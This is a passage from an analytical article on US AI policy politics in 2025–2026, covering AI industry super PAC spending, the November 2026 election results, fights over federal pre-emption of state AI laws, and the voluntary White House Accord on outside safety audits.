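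The two networks sometimes supported the same people. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future backed Representative Obernolte, calling him a proven champion of AI legislation. According to the Stanford Review, Anthropic is first on his list of campaign contributors. A few weeks after the primary, he introduced the FRONTIER Act, a national framework with audits for very large companies. Either one side misjudged him, or both find such a framework acceptable.

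### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won the House and the Senate in November, and a majority of governorships for the first time in 20 years, according to The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation*. That was bad for accelerationists, whose largest donors had mostly supported Republicans.

Leading the Future lost most of its competitive races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that its Republican arm spent over $500,000 each on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who both lost. Senator Darline Graham also lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that over $2 million of the money behind her came from the Republican arm, but Miller and colleagues report $4.8 million from Building the Future, a newer group with close links to the Leading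 the Future network.

Most of the network's candidates won, but it had put most of its general-election money into safe seats, so its overall success rate is nearly meaningless. The spending may still earn it goodwill from the winners. Public First largely stayed out of the general election, so the November results were not a test of one network's spending against the other's.

Voters didn't clearly choose the safety advocates' position either. In exit polls, 56% said AI and data centres were crucial or a major factor in their decision. But Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on data centres, which many residents don't want nearby, and people who vote against a data centre may never have thought about human extinction. Republicans were also losing all over the country for reasons unrelated to AI, so a defeated candidate who had taken AI money might have lost anyway.

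The campaign did show that the industry's money can become a liability. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". The New York Times reported that Brockman had already withdrawn a further $25 million donation in September. Manny Rutinel, who made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign in Colorado, won a seat in the House.

### Which side got the policies it wanted?

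Safety advocates' main success in Washington was Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, which he could do without a vote in Congress.

Accelerationists then sought federal pre-emption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that section on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, even though Republicans controlled both chambers and Sacks supported the idea. Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn, with the annual defence bill, and failed.

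Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. The order could not itself repeal any state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and California passed more AI bills in September 2026. Congress still had not pre-empted state AI laws by election day.

The state laws are only a partial victory for safety advocates, because SB 53 and the final version of RAISE require much less than the vetoed SB 1047. Accelerationists helped weaken the laws but could not stop them from passing.

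The White House Accord of September 2026 was another compromise. The six companies promised to accept outside auditors, adopt internal controls and have a board committee oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. Safety advocates had asked for outside scrutiny for years, and a president who opposed slowing AI down endorsed a form of that scrutiny. But the accord is voluntary, as accelerationists would prefer.

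| Measure | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts in Congress and think tanks | Safety advocates ahead of accelerationists, though companies had far more lobbyists | No good count | No good count |
| Election money for AI policy | Little on either side | Accelerationists far ahead | Accelerationists ahead, even if Anthropic counts as a safety advocate |
| Senior federal posts | Safety advocates had some allies | Accelerationists far ahead | Accelerationists far ahead |
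| Federal policy | Biden's order favoured safety advocates | Accelerationists ended the order but failed to win pre-emption | Voluntary accord, with something for each side |
| State policy | Few laws on frontier AI | Safety advocates won weakened laws | Safety advocates won more laws |

Andreessen's 2023 complaint that fearful voices dominated Washington had some basis if it referred to ideas and expert advice, but it was out of date by 2025. The claim that accelerationists control AI policy is also too strong, because they failed to get the law they wanted most even though their allies held the White House and both chambers of Congress.

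The Congress that meets in January 2027 may suit neither side. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus, wants the new House majority to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", a group that includes both Andreessen and Anthropic's founders. Senator Ed Markey has promised to send technology executives many subpoenas.
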